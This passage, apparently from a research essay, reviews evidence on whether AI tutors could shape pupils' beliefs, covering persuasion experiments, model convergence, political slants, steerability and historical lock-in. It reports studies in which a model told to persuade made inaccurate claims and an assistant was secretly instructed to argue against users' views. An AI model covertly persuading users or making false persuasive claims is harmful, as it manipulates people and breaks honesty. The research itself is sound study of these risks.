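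Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. This is evidence against Mercier's theory that people are good at judging what to accept, at least on subjects where they have little to check a claim against. In the *Levers* experiments, when researchers told one version of GPT-4o to persuade with facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

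The same ability can correct false beliefs. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI systems reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, about three times the effect of GPT-4o's default history text. A good AI tutor could therefore clear up many misconceptions. But other experimenters have used models to talk people into conspiracy theories, so the result depends on who instructs the model.

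### Eight weeks of ordinary use

People in these experiments discussed politics because researchers had asked them to. Velez and colleagues instead let people choose their own subjects. They built a general-purpose AI assistant and paid 3,160 American voters to use it regularly. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the assistant to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation.

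Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used the ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. That conversation moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users in the group never encountered the hidden argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. This rarity explains only part of the difference, because the estimated effect was still only about 0.07 SD among people who did encounter the argument. People whose usual conversations offered more openings heard it more than twice as often as those with few, but were no more persuaded. The mentions were also short, at a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive conversation.

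Users rated the instructed assistant as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to keep using it. This gives the competition argument some support, although a pupil usually can't drop a tutor that the school has chosen.

Teachers also choose the subject rather than waiting for it to come up. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to this, Velez and colleagues paid the same users to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some of them a positive account and others a balanced one. The positive account moved opinions by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD of the difference remained three weeks later. This may be the best available estimate of the effect of one slanted lesson, though the participants were paid adults.

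### What pupils do with a tutor

Pupils can ignore an AI tutor even in a timetabled lesson. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. They randomly assigned some year groups to use Khan Academy's exercises and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily sessions for pupils who were behind in maths. The other year groups kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included different practice software.

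In the second year, 96% of the pupils in the detailed records messaged Khanmigo at least once. But the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days when they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of all the messages:

- 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions.
- 24% were clicks on suggested prompts.
- 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.
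- 13% were low-effort replies such as "idk" or demands for the answer.
- 9% were off the subject, including requests for jokes.

The records cover 563 pupils and about 100,000 exercise sessions, with an average of 0.9 messages per session. The average pupil therefore sent roughly 160 messages over the school year, of which about 23 contained a question or some reasoning. Conversations in the *Levers* experiments averaged seven turns, so those 23 messages would fill about three such conversations.

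In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself, but pupils' use of it didn't detectably change. Use was also low in another AI tutoring programme. LA School Report writes that pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, when they were supposed to complete two half-hour sessions.

The Tennessee pupils' maths scores rose 0.06 to 0.08 SD more than the other year groups' over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low didn't measure pupils' opinions, and a maths tutor has few chances to influence them.

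The trial is good evidence that pupils won't necessarily pay attention to a tutor they are given. It is weaker evidence about general chatbots, because Khanmigo withholds answers and asks questions, which take effort to respond to. A pupil who gets a complete essay on the Russian Revolution from a general chatbot may type only one message and still read 800 words of the chatbot's interpretation.

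### Belief offloading

The experiments measure whether an AI system changes an opinion, but not whether people make a habit of belief offloading, which means letting the system form their opinions for them. Guingrich and colleagues distinguish this from delegating research. A pupil who asks a tutor for arguments on both sides of nuclear power and then makes up her own mind has only delegated the research, but she has offloaded the belief if she supports nuclear power mainly because the tutor does.

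Researchers have observed some parts of this process better than others. Because people were randomly assigned different versions of a text or chatbot, the groups were otherwise alike on average, so the systems must have caused the changes in belief, at least at the group level. There is also some evidence that people act on such beliefs. They revised their budgets after talking to a partisan chatbot, and when Hackenburg and colleagues let people give part of a £1 bonus to charity, an AI system raised more money than professional fundraisers did.

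Researchers know less about whether the belief lasts and guides the person in other situations. In the *Levers* experiments, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months and found that the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect was too small to distinguish from zero. In both cases the researchers asked the original question again, so they didn't learn whether the new opinion had affected what people thought about anything else.

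Someone who changes her mind after hearing good arguments has learned something, even if an AI system supplied them. The experiments mostly can't distinguish her from someone who deferred to the system. A direct test would tell people afterwards that the system had been instructed to argue for one side, and ask them to defend their new opinion. The debriefings on the writing program come close to this, and they didn't change people's opinions. People may have found their own reasons, or they may not have realised where their opinions came from.

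Clearer evidence of deference comes from a much simpler task. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad and then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their own answer about a third of the time when the system disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Judging faces is very different from forming a political opinion, and no experiment described here has tracked whether people defer more as they get used to a system. So researchers have observed parts of belief offloading, but have not shown that it becomes a habit.

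### From one conversation to years of lessons

The evidence is thinnest on how years of AI tutoring affect children's worldviews, the question that matters most for schools. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 818 papers collected up to October 2025. Only 20 gave strong evidence of cause and effect, and most of that evidence was short-term. Fourteen of the 20 were about students, half of them at university and half at secondary school. The review groups outcomes under maths, literacy, other school subjects and social and emotional skills, with no category for political, moral or religious beliefs. It identifies no study that followed children's worldviews over years of AI tutoring. The Khanmigo trial, published since, lasted two years but measured only maths.

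No study of whether AI tutors change beliefs could have covered a whole childhood yet. Khan Academy launched Khanmigo in 2023, so a child who started school at six that year is now about nine.

Multiplying the effect of one lesson by the number of lessons does not give a sound estimate of the effect over years. If two short history texts move opinions by 0.14 SD, multiplying would imply that a hundred such pairs move them by 14 SD, which is absurd. Effects fade between lessons, and repeating an argument may add little to the effect of the first lesson. The total effect over years depends almost entirely on how much the effects fade and how much repetition adds.

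Suppose a tutor gives one slanted lesson a month for ten months of each year, and a single lesson moves pupils' opinions by 0.10 SD. The table shows how far their opinions would have moved two months after the last lesson, under three assumptions.

| Assumption | After one school year | After ten school years |
|---|---|---|
| Each lesson's effect shrinks by 60% every month | 0.03 SD | 0.03 SD |
| 15% of each lesson's effect lasts for good, and the rest is gone within two months | 0.15 SD | 1.5 SD |
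| 15% of the first lesson's effect lasts, and later lessons only refresh it | 0.015 SD | 0.015 SD |

The results for ten years differ by a factor of 100. The first assumption matches what *Levers* found after one month, but it implies that practically nothing would be left after ten months, when Hackenburg and colleagues still found 15%. The second assumption fits both findings, but nobody knows whether that 15% lasts any longer or accumulates. Over ten years, the second assumption would turn an even split of opinion into 93% against 7%, a far larger shift than the Nazi and East German schools achieved. The third assumption has some support, because the users who heard more arguments for or against basic income were not more persuaded.

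Multiplying the effects is therefore unjustified, but so is dismissing them because they are small or fade. After one year, the second assumption gives 0.15 SD, similar to the effect of three years of Chinese politics lessons. Unlike the experiments, schools also return to the same subject year after year, test pupils on it and have them explain it to one another, all of which could slow the fading.

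The experiments also used adults, so their results may not apply to children. Children have less knowledge to set against a slanted account, but many of them hardly use the tutor, so the effect on their beliefs could be larger or smaller than in adults.

To narrow the range without slanting any child's education, researchers could give adults the same slanted course in one, five or twenty sessions, measure their opinions a year after the last session, and then tell them about the slant. If twenty sessions had no more lasting effect than one, there would be much less reason to fear that small slants build up over a school career. If the effect kept growing with the number of sessions, even a slant as small as GPT-4o's would be a serious matter in a tutor that children use for years.

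## Whether different AI tutors teach the same things

If three or four companies supplied most of the world's AI tutors, their separate ownership would be a kind of external pluralism and would make capture harder. But it would protect pupils from shared mistakes only if the companies' models gave different answers.

### Why separately built models may converge

Rival companies train their models on much of the same public web, so the models pick up a similar balance of opinion. The companies also use similar methods for further training. If raters at two companies both prefer cautious, technical answers, both companies' models will learn to give them.

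Developers can also train a new model on a strong model's answers, and the new model may then inherit the first one's slant. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, inherited its censorship of political questions. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that the American company NVIDIA used text from Chinese developers' models to further train one of its own. A school that chose an American tutor to avoid Chinese influence could therefore be using a model trained partly on Chinese models' output without knowing it.

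### Repeated answers and narrowed topics

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Software scored how close pairs of answers were in meaning, from about 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. Answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the models, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

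*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison makes the models look more alike than they are, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and some vocabulary. Even pairs of answers that Schaeffer and colleagues picked out for expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. The models still converge somewhat, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs did.

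Counting ideas is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since ancient Greece, so it is hard to say whether the models' answers are less varied than people's. The researchers tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that AI had written most of them. Across 12 topics, the most effective requests for more originality cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, but didn't reliably increase the number of different ideas.

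Shared omissions, such as every tutor leaving out the same solution to a public problem, matter more than shared metaphors. *Narrowing the Horizon* looked for such omissions by asking eight families of open-weight models for the best way to tackle climate change, using 64 wordings of the question and 50 answers to each. It compared versions that had only learned from text with versions that had been trained further. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high for large models with further training as for smaller ones without it. Models with further training mentioned changes to society or the economic system much less often.

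Further training also narrowed the models' answers about poverty and homelessness. It made them much more likely to suggest a universal basic income and much less likely to suggest reforming how landlords operate. Some of this narrowing may have improved the answers. It also varied between models. Further training made the open-weight models less likely to mention nuclear power, but fast, cheap models from four leading companies mentioned it often.

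### Shared slants and national differences

Most models also lean the same way politically. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) had 27 models write essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online test. Most models scored as economically left-wing and socially liberal. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models to two surveys of values with those of thousands of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese changed this only slightly.

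On other questions the models differ widely. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) showed four models the texts of 5,555 United Nations resolutions on which countries had disagreed, and asked whether they would support each one. GPT-5 supported 97.3% and DeepSeek only 37.8%. On resolutions since 2001, DeepSeek's answers matched China's votes less closely than they matched the votes of any other permanent member of the Security Council. So a developer's nationality is a poor guide to its model's general outlook.

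A model's country of origin is a better guide to its answers on subjects that the developer's government treats as sensitive. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) put 24 political questions to nine models. DeepSeek took the Chinese government's side on all five questions about China, while the other models mostly took the opposite side. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) asked four models to choose between two countries' accounts of historical events. On events involving the United States and China, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the American account 81% of the time. The Chinese model Qwen 2.5 chose the American account 31% of the time and the Chinese account 21%, and most often called the two equally correct. But the Russian model GigaChat-Max chose the American account 71% of the time.

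Models can also favour particular ways of teaching. For *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) surveyed a panel of experts and then had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 choose between pairs of classroom scenarios. Where the experts agreed, for example that pupils should discover patterns for themselves, GPT-5.1's choices mostly matched their views. Where the experts were divided, it still showed firm preferences. Only one of 17 experts wanted an AI system to give emotional support itself rather than refer pupils to people or do both, but GPT-5.1 preferred scenarios about emotions to those on any other theme. Autenrieth tested only this model, in German, so it isn't clear whether other companies' models share its preferences.

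### One dispute, several tutors

India and Pakistan have both claimed Kashmir since the partition of British India in 1947. When Alali and colleagues asked nine models which side was justified, eight favoured India and the ninth gave no clear answer. The researchers asked each question in three wordings, and eight of the nine models gave an opposite answer to at least one of them, so the agreement may not reflect a shared doctrine. The results varied across their other questions.

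| Question | Usual answers | Models that gave an opposite answer to at least one wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who is justified over Kashmir? | India 8, unclear 1 | 8 of 9 |
| Who is justified over the Kuril Islands? | Japan 7, Russia 2 | 4 of 9 |
| Who owns Crimea? | Ukraine 8, Russia 1 | 1 of 9 |
| Is China violating human rights in Xinjiang? | Yes 8, no 1 | 0 of 9 |

The disagreement over Xinjiang is real, because DeepSeek answered no however the researchers worded the question, and the other models always answered yes. The two models that favoured Russia on the Kurils both gave the opposite answer under another wording, so that disagreement may be largely due to chance. Mistral's answer on Crimea was stable, but "owns" is ambiguous, and the answer may refer to who controls the territory.

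These questions also push models to pick a side, whereas a good tutor would probably explain both claims. Two tutors' explanations can differ without either being wrong. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) quotes two accurate AI accounts of how the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians began. One, from a Qwen model, stressed that "Arab leaders rejected the UN Partition Plan". The other described Jewish and Arab national movements that both wanted self-determination in the same territory. A pupil could reasonably blame one side after reading the first account and neither after reading the second.

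Researchers could compare how two tutors teach a partition or a war by asking each the same question many times in different words and recording the events included, the parties blamed and the conclusions drawn in each answer. The tutors differ if the variation between their answers is larger than the variation among each tutor's own answers.

The language of a question can affect the answer more than the choice of tutor does. Alali and colleagues found that models tended to support the country whose language they were using. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* cites a study in which 15 of 17 models answered questions about Taiwan's sovereignty differently in Chinese and English. It also reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 passed all ten questions in a benchmark on Taiwan when the questions were written in the traditional characters used there, but only one when they were written in the simplified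 characters used in mainland China. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) similarly found that answers in Hungarian departed from the consensus on the population of Transylvania, a region of Romania that once belonged to Hungary. One tutor could therefore teach different histories in neighboring countries, and several tutors in the same country could all teach the local version.

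### How far instructions can move a model

Schools might get variety from one model by giving it different instructions. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested how much instructions change the political views that seven leading models express. They wrote 12 descriptions of people with moderate to extreme political views and told each model to answer 70 political questions as each of these people, and also without a description. They repeated everything ten times, which gave 63,700 answers. The instructions explained 88% of the variation in economic views and 93% in social views, while differences between models explained less than 3%.

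The experiment was bound to find a large effect of instructions because the researchers chose descriptions from across the political spectrum. Some models' answers could still have stayed the same, but the answers of all seven shifted. Bućan and colleagues contrast this with another audit that kept the instructions fixed and varied the questionnaire, in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation. A school that keeps the provider's settings is closer to the conditions of that second audit, so its choice of provider may matter a lot.

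Choosing an answer on a five-point scale is also easier than arguing for it. When Azzopardi and Moshfeghi asked models to write essays from extreme viewpoints, the positions a model would argue for covered from under 1% to 67% of the political compass, depending on the model. Most models wouldn't argue for strongly authoritarian positions. Newer models generally had wider ranges than older ones, and many of the models tested are now out of date. A tutor with a narrow range could still describe a banned party's programme, but might be unable to show pupils why anyone found it convincing.

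Some apparent changes of view may be superficial. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) found that telling a model to take a left-wing or right-wing position often had little effect, while showing it a few sample answers worked better. When they reversed the questions, so that "yes" meant the opposite position, most of the models they retested moved away from the intended position. These models may have changed how often they said yes more than which policies they supported. The newer GPT-5 models moved in the intended direction both times.

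Steerability also makes misuse easier. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tested five mid-sized models on 500 events about which governments or political movements have promoted false accounts. The requests included book chapters and museum labels. Depending on the model, 11% to 32% of answers to neutral requests failed to match the factual account, compared with 81% to 97% of answers to requests for the false version. Salnikov and colleagues found that telling models to answer as a "Chinese patriot" made all four choose China's account over America's at least 93% of the time, while telling them to be unbiased changed little. Having several providers gives pupils little protection from their own education ministry if every provider's model follows the ministry's instructions.

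### Whether the majority's way of thinking is built in

Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, argue that changing a model's answers can't give minorities an equal place in it. Most writing on the web comes from dominant cultures, so their assumptions become the model's default. Training blends this writing into billions of numbers, and nobody can pick out a particular influence and remove it. Further training and instructions change the model's answers, but not what Abiri and Towfigh call its epistemic foundation. Minority ways of thinking are included in the model, but as departures from the norm.

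Abiri and Towfigh give the example of a religious school. It can choose its own library books, but it can't build its own model, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars and requires more text than most minorities have. If the school uses an AI-assisted curriculum, it also brings in secular, Western habits of reasoning. They conclude that the law should regulate how companies build models, including the training data, and not just the models' output.

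The steerability results are the best objection. If a page of instructions can move seven models across most of the political spectrum, a religious school may not need its own model. It could describe its outlook in the instructions and give the tutor its own texts to consult. *Narrowing the Horizon* also casts doubt on how much of the problem comes from the web. Models trained only on text gave the most varied answers, and much of the narrowing came with further training, which companies can change more easily. A model trained specially on climate questions kept more of the variety.

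But the tests of steerability mostly measure opinions on questions that someone else has chosen. A tutor could give a religious school's answer on abortion and still treat scripture, which the school regards as an authority, as one opinion to weigh against others. When the seven models in Bućan and colleagues' study were told to be strongly authoritarian, their answers shifted on much the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.79 between models. The models seem to represent an authoritarian's beliefs in similar ways, and they might also all represent the beliefs of a devout Muslim or a Quechua farmer as an outsider would.

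Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily remove its slant. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* examined models altered to no longer refuse questions, and found that their answers about Taiwan still depended on which Chinese characters the question used. This supports Abiri and Towfigh's view that some slants lie deeper than the rules about what a model may say, but it doesn't rule out correcting them with instructions or further training.

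Teachers from a minority community could help settle the question by judging lessons without knowing which model wrote them. Some lessons would come from an ordinary model given the community's instructions and texts, and others from a model that developers had also trained on the community's writing. If the teachers found both sets equally faithful to how they reason and teach, Abiri and Towfigh's case for regulating training would be much weaker.

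## Whether a mistaken consensus would last

If AI tutors taught most of humanity the same mistake, the harm would depend largely on whether the next generation corrected it. Some beliefs, like the multiplication table, last because anyone can check them. Under lock-in, a belief or value would probably last even if it were wrong, because the means of correcting it have weakened.

### MacAskill on the persistence of values

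In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can still shape but may at some point set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls three of his claims contentious: that society is fairly malleable now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from early plasticity to later rigidity. According to The Philosopher, MacAskill's example of lasting values comes from China's Warring States period (about 475 to 221 BCE), when Confucians, Legalists, Daoists and others competed for rulers' support. The Han dynasty later made Confucianism the official teaching, and it kept that status for most of the next two thousand years.

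In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill accepts that values have usually changed a great deal, because rulers die and can't fix their successors' values or set up institutions that reliably carry out their wishes afterwards. Rebellions, inventions and foreign rivals also upset their plans. He thinks advanced AI could remove these obstacles. For example, a world government could order an AI system to enforce a constitution forever, and use stored copies of the original system to check that later versions hadn't drifted.

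Education matters most for the values of the next generation. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck, who suggested that science advances as older scientists die and newcomers with better views replace them. Moral progress may work the same way, but only if the people raising each generation don't put "too heavy a thumb on the scales". An AI tutor that passed on today's values too effectively could stop that progress, even if its owners had good intentions.

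However, MacAskill is mostly writing about artificial beings whose makers could choose their preferences, and he isn't confident that any of this will happen. An AI tutor is a much cruder way to shape values. China's new politics textbooks failed to persuade most of the students who disagreed with the government. A tutor alone probably couldn't make a society's values permanent, but it could make a mistake harder to correct.

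### China's imperial examinations

The longest test of a fixed curriculum began in 1313, when China's Mongol rulers revived the examinations for choosing officials. They based them on a set of Confucian classics, which candidates had to interpret as the philosopher Zhu Xi and his school had done. Later dynasties kept this core curriculum, with some interruptions and changes, until 1905.

*Late Traditional Chinese Civilization in Motion, 1400–1900* (Elman, 2014) estimates that 1.5 million men took the local examinations every two years around 1500, and 4.5 million by 1850. About 95% of candidates never became officials. State schools did little teaching and mostly served as testing centres. Boys learned at home or in schools run by families, charities and temples, often from men who had failed the examinations. Thousands of separate teachers taught much the same material because one examination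 determined what was worth learning. In a country with a single national exam, twenty competing AI tutors could also end up teaching much the same material.

Yasheng Huang, an economist at MIT, argues that the imperial examinations narrowed Chinese thought. *The exam that broke society* describes boys who began memorising at three to five years old and had about 400,000 characters of text to learn. Candidates then had to write an "eight-legged essay", with sections in a fixed order and sentences in matching pairs. The approved commentary taught obedience to rulers, elders and men. The examinations also used up time and talent. Men who passed the final stage under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) were 32 on average, and one was 59. Huang thinks they had little energy left for new ideas, and that this helps explain why Chinese technology stagnated and why China had no equivalent of Britain's Royal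 Society.

Huang suspects that rulers chose Confucianism partly for convenience. Examiners needed a standard text to mark so many candidates, and the Confucian classics were by far the longest, with 11,184 paragraphs against 1,783 for Legalism. Several of the emperors who built up the exam system weren't Confucians themselves. If he is right, a doctrine can become entrenched because it is easy to test, even if no one in power cares much about it.

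Elman's evidence makes the system look less rigid. The examinations left out poetry from 1370 to 1756, but educated people went on writing it. By the end of the Ming there were at least 1,000 private academies, and under the Qing dynasty (1644–1911) there were about 4,000. Some became centres of dissent, although they often suffered politically for it. Failed candidates became doctors, novelists and publishers. Officials also changed the examinations, adding questions on astronomy and the calendar and later requiring candidates to know more of the classics. Elman warns against seeing the system as a consistent attempt to impose "mindless orthodoxy", since tired examiners ranked the essays rather haphazardly.

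The two accounts are compatible. Educated Chinese people thought about many things outside the syllabus, yet for more than five centuries ambitious families had good reason to treat the same few books as the measure of learning. Dissent may even have helped the system survive. Elman's encyclopedia article *Examination Systems, China* says that periodic questioning from within gave the examinations credibility. Huang's claim about technology is harder to assess, because China differed from Europe in many other ways.

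Elman describes how Qing scholars studied the ancient texts closely in order to restore them, but gave later critics the tools to undermine their authority. After Japan defeated China in the war of 1894–95, reformers called the old learning backward and pointed to Western science as the alternative. The court abolished the examinations only ten years after the war, and the dynasty fell soon afterwards. Both the defeat and the alternative came from abroad. If everyone in the world had the same teacher, there would be no differently taught society to provide either.

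### Germany after 1945 and Eastern Europe after 1989

Germany's schools changed course much faster. The Allies closed them in 1945, withdrew the Nazi textbooks and reopened most schools that autumn. American officials had found German schoolbooks from before 1933 in a library at Columbia University, and they reprinted some for emergency use. They included a note explaining that the books weren't entirely suitable but were the best available. The Allies dismissed many teachers who had belonged to the Nazi Party. Some of the older teachers who stayed had trained before Hitler took power and could remember teaching something else. From the early 1950s, German and French historians met to remove national prejudices from each other's textbooks.

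In the Soviet zone, the authorities trained tens of thousands of new teachers in short courses and soon replaced one official doctrine with another. So a change of rulers can end a false consensus without giving pupils a choice of views.

Communist teaching began to collapse before the governments did. In 1988 the Soviet Union cancelled its school history exams because the textbooks had become indefensible. After the Berlin Wall fell, East German schools dropped the compulsory civics course, and West German publishers supplied new books within months. Many people in Poland knew that Soviet police had murdered thousands of Polish officers at Katyn and elsewhere in 1940, although the official account blamed the Germans. They had learned of the murders from relatives, foreign radio stations, and the underground publishers and lecturers of the 1970s and 1980s. Moscow admitted the crime in April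 1990.

In both Germany and Eastern Europe, three things made a quick reversal possible:

- New rulers, or old ones who had changed their minds, had the authority to withdraw the official account.
- Books, broadcasts and scholars beyond the old government's control supplied something to replace it.
- Enough teachers and parents knew another account, or were willing to learn one, to pass it on.

North Korea's government has taught one doctrine since 1948. The same family still rules and punishes people for listening to foreign broadcasts. Outsiders can't tell how many North Koreans believe what they learned at school, but nobody has been able to change the lessons.

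Lessons can also be replaced faster than beliefs. Some of the attitudes that pupils grew up with in Nazi Germany and East Germany outlasted those states. A reversal can itself be undone, as when Russia gave its oldest pupils a new state history textbook in 2023 that defends the invasion of Ukraine.

### How sharing evidence can mislead a group

A good idea can disappear without anyone suppressing it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman shows how in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). Four medical researchers are considering a new treatment that is in fact better than the old one. They put the chance that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment they favour, so only the last two try the new one. Both get disappointing results, of a kind that has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

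Suppose all four see both results. For each result, they multiply the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6. The most optimistic researcher began with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or 1.94. After two results her odds are 0.86, a probability of 46%. The others' probabilities are lower still, so all four return to the old treatment, and nobody collects the evidence that would show their mistake. If she had seen only her own result, her probability would have been about 56%, and she would have tried the new treatment again. The chance of two unlucky results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

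Zollman then simulated groups in which each researcher started with a random belief, used the treatment that looked better, and updated on their own results and those of the colleagues they could see. With ten researchers and treatments that work 50% and 50.1% of the time, the group settled on the better treatment in about 89% of runs when everyone saw all the results, and in 97% when each researcher saw only two neighbours' results. Limited sharing keeps unlucky results from reaching everyone at once, but it makes the group much slower to settle.

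The benefit of limited sharing shrinks quickly as the better treatment's advantage grows. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that it almost disappears if the better treatment works 51% of the time, and is gone at 52.5%. Larger groups also need limited sharing less. With 100 researchers and the original tiny difference between treatments, full sharing succeeded 99% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while limited sharing always succeeded but took 1,977. Rosenstock and colleagues would rather have some researchers keep testing the less promising option than hide good data from anyone. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, agrees that variety matters mainly for hard problems. He adds that in several experiments with people, limiting information sometimes helped groups solve such problems.

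The world has far more than 100 people, but a billion pupils with the same tutor would not provide as much independent evidence as a billion researchers. If early trials slightly favoured teaching fractions with pizza slices and every AI tutor adopted the method, no classes would be left using number lines, so nobody could find out whether they worked better. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* reports a similar danger in simulated research communities. When an AI system gave all teams the same advice, they settled too early on inferior solutions, unless the problem split neatly into parts and the teams relied on the system only moderately. Advice tailored to each team helped in more situations.

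### When AI systems learn from the people they teach

Zollman's researchers learn from experiments. AI systems also learn from people, who may in turn have learned from AI systems. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe what can happen with a model of one AI system and many users, all trying to estimate an unknown number:

1. In each round, every user makes a new measurement, with some random error.
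2. Each user combines all their measurements so far with what the AI system last told them.
3. The AI system combines the users' views and broadcasts the result.
4. The users treat this as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own earlier views.

The same evidence therefore gets counted again and again. Whether this matters depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI system gives to each user's view, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI system's view, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. With *N* − 1 users, a view that travels from the AI system to the users and back comes out with its weight multiplied by

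(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this multiplier is above 1, old evidence gains weight on every trip and eventually outweighs the new measurements. With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, the multiplier is 1.21, and after 20 trips an early error counts about 45 times as much as it did at first. With both weights at 0.09, the multiplier is 0.81, and the error shrinks to about 1.5% of its original weight. In simulations, every run with a multiplier of 1.1 settled on a wrong number with high confidence, while the runs at 0.9 moved towards the truth.

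A system with a billion users may still be below the threshold because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people give each individual less weight as a group grows. If the AI system simply averages its users' views, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and the multiplier is λ₂. Lock-in then requires users to trust the AI system more than themselves. Many adults wouldn't trust it that much, though a twelve-year-old learning chemistry probably should.

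The model also leaves out conversations between users, fact-checking, and anything the AI system learns from sources other than its users. A system that checks a mathematical proof step by step has evidence that doesn't depend on its users' opinions. This protection against a mistaken consensus is weaker for questions about how to live, because there may be nothing comparable to check.

Qiu and colleagues also had 100 simulated people discuss controversial topics with an AI authority that could see all their views. Over 200 rounds, opinions bunched together near one extreme or the other. But the same small language model played both the people and the authority, so the result may reflect that model's behavior more than people's.

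Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is mixed. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages, using about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, as the feedback theory predicts. They don't know why, and call the evidence early-stage. People's messages also depend on what they use the chatbot for, so the messages could become less varied without any change in beliefs.

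In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ask when an AI system that learns from people makes them better informed. In their model, each person starts with one piece of evidence and repeatedly averages their view with those of the people they listen to. An AI system takes a weighted average of everyone's views and feeds it back to them. The best outcome is that everyone ends up with the unweighted average of the original evidence.

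Suppose a majority and a minority each listen mostly to people in their own group. The majority's views already get too much weight, and an AI system that updates quickly learns from these distorted views and passes the distortion back to its users. Its developers could weight the data differently, but the right weights depend on how separate the groups are and who uses the system, which nobody knows exactly. Some choices of weights reliably improve on having no AI system if updates are slow enough, but none do if updates are too fast.

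Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global system with several local ones, each of which learns from people who know about a particular topic. The local systems always help, and replacing them with a global one makes people worse informed on at least one topic. This supports having several tutors, but only if they learn from different people. Nobody in Acemoglu and colleagues' model gets new evidence after the start, so a mistaken consensus can't be corrected. The users in Qiu and colleagues' model keep taking measurements but can still get stuck in a mistaken consensus. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) concludes that strong enough feedback can amplify small errors even when nobody is malicious or irrational.

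### Correcting every tutor at once

The Allies had to find paper, print books and replace teachers, while a provider or ministry that wanted to correct an AI tutor could do so in every classroom at once. But if the provider or ministry had caused the error on purpose, someone else would need the power to overrule or replace it. Germany and Eastern Europe got new rulers, but nobody can count on that. MacAskill fears that advanced AI would make rulers harder to remove.

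Bad changes can spread just as fast. The Nazis took several years to replace the schoolbooks they inherited, and they couldn't remove the copies in New York. A government that captured an AI tutor could change its lessons overnight, and no record of the old lessons would remain unless someone had saved the earlier model or its answers. Open-weight models offer some protection because their developers can't alter copies that other people already run, though this also means they can't correct mistakes in those copies.

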